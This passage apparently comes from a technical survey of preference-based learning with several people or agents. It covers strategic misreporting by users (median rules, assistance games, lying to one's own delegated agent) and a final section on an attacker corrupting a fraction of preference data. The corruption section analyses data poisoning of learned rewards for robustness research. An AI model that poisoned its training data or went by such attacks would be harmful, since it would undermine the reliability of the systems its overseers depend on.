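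Suppose three owners put weights of −3, 1 and 1 on tidiness, and the planner can set tidiness anywhere from −1 to 1. The weights sum to −1, so a planner that adds rewards chooses an untidy kitchen. Either owner who likes tidiness could reverse this by reporting a weight of 3. The median weight is 1, so the median rule chooses a tidy kitchen. The owner who hates tidiness can't change that even by reporting −100, and the other two already have what they want. But the median rule prevents exaggeration by ignoring how strongly people feel, so it chooses the tidy kitchen even though the true total reward is −1 there and 1 in the untidy one.

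With fitted rather than known weights, lying can still pay a little, because errors can push a median across zero. The possible gain is at most proportional to $\kappa_i\sqrt{d/n}$, up to a logarithmic factor, where $\kappa_i$ measures how well person $i$'s comparisons cover *every* policy. Covering the best policy isn't enough here, since a lie could lead the planner anywhere. The loss of welfare is at most of the order of

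$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + k\,\kappa^*\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}},$$

where $\kappa^*$ measures coverage of the best policy. If the number of people doubles, each of them has to answer four times as many questions to keep the second term the same. The factor $k$ remains even if everyone has identical rewards and nobody has a reason to lie.

Kleine Buening and colleagues say the first term vanishes as more people take part, but their proof omits a necessary condition, that the population's median weight equals its average weight. If a third of the population has a weight of −3 and the rest have a weight of 1, the median rule selects the wrong kitchen however many people take part. The guarantee also assumes independent features, so it doesn't cover Ana and Ben's kitchen, the example used to motivate it, where the faster plan was less tidy.

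### Demonstrations that cost something

Ana loses nothing by giving a false label, because she can click on a recording she dislikes and never has to live with it. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies people who communicate by acting, so lying can reduce their own reward. It extends the single-person assistance game to one machine and several people with private rewards. The machine tries to maximise the sum of those rewards, while each person pursues their own.

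Even when people behave honestly, the machine may not learn which option is best for the group. Suppose one person values onion soup at 0.55 and leek soup at 0.45, and another values tomato soup at 0.55 and leek soup at 0.45. Leek soup has the highest total, 0.9, but if each person cooks only their favourite, the machine never learns that either of them likes it. It then serves onion or tomato soup, for a total of 0.55, which is 0.35 less than leek soup would provide each day. With only one person, who always picks the best option, the machine could simply copy them. Fickinger and colleagues propose that the machine carry out a person's choice only if that person hasn't chosen it before, which gives people a reason to reveal their second and third choices.

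The problem is worse when people misreport what they want to influence the machine. In a second paper also titled *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) examine a standard method that fits one reward to everyone's demonstrations, so that the machine's behaviour matches their average. Suppose Ana wants 6 grams of salt in the soup and Ben wants 2. If both are honest, the machine uses 4. But if Ana demonstrates 10 grams and Ben still demonstrates 2, the machine uses the 6 grams she wants. The paper gives a fast procedure for finding such a demonstration in larger problems, so the difficulty of the calculation doesn't prevent manipulation.

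Ana has less reason to exaggerate if she has to eat the soup she salts. Let $\tau_i$ be person $i$'s demonstration and $g(\tau_1,\dots,\tau_N)$ the machine's resulting behaviour. The person maximises

$$\beta R_i(\tau_i) + \mathbb{E}\big[R_i(g(\tau_1,\dots,\tau_N))\big],$$

where $\beta$ is the importance of the demonstration itself compared with what the machine does later. Suppose Ana's loss from any soup is the square of its distance from 6 grams. With $\beta = 0$, she demonstrates 10 grams. With $\beta = 1$, her best demonstration is 6.8 grams.

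If a dishonest demonstration always makes a person worse off by at least $\gamma$ when it happens, and the machine's behaviour can never bring that person more than $M$, then honesty is the best strategy under any method of learning once $\beta$ is large enough that $\beta\gamma > M$. In the salt example, $\gamma$ is zero because Ana can exaggerate by a tiny amount and lose almost nothing, so a little exaggeration persists at any $\beta$.

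Even a modest penalty for lying can help. Fickinger and colleagues consider three people who vote among three options, with ties broken at random. Suppose one voter values the options at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the other two people each vote for a different one of the voter's two less preferred options. An honest vote produces a three-way tie, worth 0.33 on average, while a vote for the second choice makes it win and is worth 0.4. If voters must instead vote by carrying out their chosen option once themselves, with $\beta = 1$, honesty is worth 0.33 + 0.5 = 0.83 and lying is worth 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. Over all possible values that add up to 1, the share of voters who could ever gain by lying falls from a third to a ninth.

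This protection is weakest when the machine's later behaviour matters most. For example, someone who cooks one meal for a machine that will then cook for a year has a very small $\beta$.

### Lying to one's own agent

When each person speaks for one agent, the learner can fit that agent's reward from that person's labels alone, without averaging across people. A person can still gain by lying, because their labels affect how the other agents play.

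Suppose Ana and Ben each own a delivery robot, and the robots meet at a narrow bridge. Each robot can yield or dare. This is the game of chicken. Each cell lists Ana's payoff first.

| | Ben's robot yields | Ben's robot dares |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana's robot yields** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Ana's robot dares** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

The game has two equilibria in which one robot dares and the other yields, and a third in which each dares half the time. If the learner returns the third because it treats the owners alike, each owner gets 2 on average.

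Ana now answers as if a crash were worth 2 to her. In her fitted rewards, daring is always better than yielding, so her robot always dares. Ben's robot then does best by yielding, which gives Ana 4 and Ben 1. No single answer proves that she is misreporting, because an honest owner would sometimes give the same one. When the choice is between a crash and a run in which only her robot yields, Ana chooses the crash 73% of the time, while an honest owner would choose it 27% of the time under the Bradley-Terry model.

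Ben can do the same. If both owners lie, both robots dare, and both owners get 0. The choice between honesty and lying is therefore a game of its own:

| | Ben is honest | Ben lies |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana is honest** | 2, 2 | 1, 4 |
| **Ana lies** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

This is another game of chicken. If both owners play its mixed equilibrium, each lies two thirds of the time, so both lie in four cases out of nine. Each owner's expected payoff is then 1.33, less than if both had been honest.

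Even if the designer rules out any fitted reward that makes a crash attractive, Ana can gain by exaggerating how bad a crash is, provided that the learner keeps returning the mixed equilibrium. Suppose she reports that a crash is worth −8. To keep Ana's robot indifferent between its actions, Ben's robot must now yield 90% of the time instead of 50%. Ana's robot still dares half the time, because that proportion depends on Ben's reward. Her true average payoff is 3.2. Which lie benefits Ana therefore depends on how the learner chooses among equilibria.

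Chicken is a standard example of the value of commitment. *Elements of Game Theory* (2015) describes a seemingly irrational commitment to lethal risk as the game's most effective strategy. Ana's false labels create such a commitment, because her robot will dare even when daring is bad for her.

Economists call the same idea *strategic delegation*. A firm's owner may gain by paying a manager for sales as well as profit, because rivals produce less when they expect an aggressive competitor. *Game Manipulators* (2023), a study of binding contracts, cites a classic paper on the subject, Steven Sklivas's *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives* (1987).

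*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (2024) models delegation as two games with the same moves but different payoffs, one for the agents and one for the people they represent. It measures the people's loss as the difference between the highest welfare they could achieve and the welfare their agents produce. If welfare is the sum of the owners' payoffs, the highest possible total in the robot example is 6. The loss is 2 if both owners are honest, 1 if only Ana lies and 6 if both lie. Ana's lie alone raises the total, although it makes Ben worse off.

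Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, study this problem for agents that learn by playing each other repeatedly. Each user gives their agent a private number, such as a production cost, which the agent uses to calculate rewards. The agents keep their regret small, so their average play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium of the *reported* game. Kolumbus and Nisan ask which reports form an equilibrium among the users.

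In one example, two firms choose how much to produce, and the market price is 1 minus their total output. Each firm's true cost is 1/2 per unit.

| Reported costs | Outputs | Price | True profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 and 1/2 (both honest) | 1/6 and 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/36 and 1/36 |
| 3/8 and 1/2 (the first firm lies) | 1/4 and 1/8 | 5/8 | 1/32 and 1/64 |
| 2/5 and 2/5 (both lie) | 1/5 and 1/5 | 3/5 | 1/50 and 1/50 |

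The first firm reports a lower cost to its own agent, which makes that agent produce too much. The rival's agent produces less in response, and this more than makes up for the first firm's extra cost. When both firms do this, their profits fall 28% below the level under honest reporting. The reports of 2/5 are still an equilibrium, since neither firm gains by changing its own report.

Misreporting doesn't always hurt the other user. Kolumbus and Nisan also describe a game in which one agent has an action that is best whatever the other agent does. Its user still gains by misreporting, and when both users misreport, both do better than if they had been honest. In general, a user whose agent has such an action can gain by misreporting if committing first to a different action would give the user a better outcome and the agent accepts a wide enough range of reports.

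Their theory covers games where the agents' average play settles on a known equilibrium. Chicken doesn't guarantee this when Ana and Ben report honestly, but Ana's first lie does. If daring is always best for her robot according to its reward, the reported game has only one coarse correlated equilibrium, in which her robot dares and Ben's yields.

### When someone has altered the data

Labels can also be false for reasons other than self-interest. Nika and colleagues assume the worst case, in which an attacker inspects the whole dataset and rewrites up to a fraction $\epsilon$ of its entries, including the recordings, to do the most harm. The table shows how the guaranteed limit on the gap grows with $\epsilon$.

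| What the clean data cover | Solution the learner looks for | Growth of the limit with $\epsilon$ |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (uniform coverage) | Nash equilibrium | Almost proportional to $\epsilon$ |
| An equilibrium and one-agent departures from it (unilateral coverage) | Nash equilibrium | Proportional to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ |
| The same | Coarse correlated equilibrium | Proportional to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ |

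If the share of corrupted entries rises from 1% to 4%, the limit on the error from corruption roughly quadruples under uniform coverage and doubles under unilateral coverage. The slower growth is no advantage, because the unilateral limit depends on the square root of the share, which is much larger than the share itself when the share is small. The square root of 0.01, for example, is 0.1. Collecting more data with the same share of corruption reduces only the error due to chance.

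Under uniform coverage, the learner can estimate every reward weight accurately despite the attack by using a trimmed version of the usual fit, which sets aside the comparisons that fit worst. Thin coverage makes an attack easier. Suppose only 100 of a dataset's 10,000 comparisons show what happens when Ben's robot departs from the equilibrium. An attacker who controls 1% of the data can rewrite all 100. The limits in the table therefore also get worse as coverage gets thinner.

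With unilateral coverage, many rewards may fit the surviving data, and the learner has to guard against the worst of them. Nika and colleagues search for the worst rewards by repeatedly adjusting them in the direction that increases the estimated gap. They can't calculate that direction exactly, so they approximate it from the recorded play, which covers the equilibrium and the departures from it.

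After this step, the learner still has to find a joint policy with a small gap. For a Nash equilibrium, this requires comparing every joint policy, which is infeasible. The efficient algorithm targets a coarse correlated equilibrium instead, because its conditions are linear in each one-step game. The largest gain from a departure is then a convex function of the joint distribution, so the search can't get stuck at a low point that isn't the lowest. Simple learning rules can solve the resulting game between a planner who picks the distribution and imaginary opponents who pick the departures.

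These theorems cover games with linear rewards and transitions, in which the clean labels follow the Bradley-Terry model. Nika and colleagues say they know of no suitable robust fitting method for more general rewards. The bounds can also be very loose in long games. Under unilateral coverage, the corruption term grows with the number of steps to the power 2.5, while the largest possible gap grows only in proportion to the number of steps. For a 400-step episode of Overcooked, ignoring all other factors, the bound is informative only if the attacker has altered fewer than about one comparison in 64 million.

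Even a tight limit on the Nash gap wouldn't protect Ben from Ana. If the data compare the four outcomes at the bridge equally often, her false claim that a crash is worth 2 changes only about 13% of her labels. Her robot then dares and Ben's yields. This is also an equilibrium under the owners' true rewards, so the Nash gap is zero. The gap rises only if Ben lies too. Both robots then dare, and the gap is 2 because each owner would gain 1 if only their own robot yielded.
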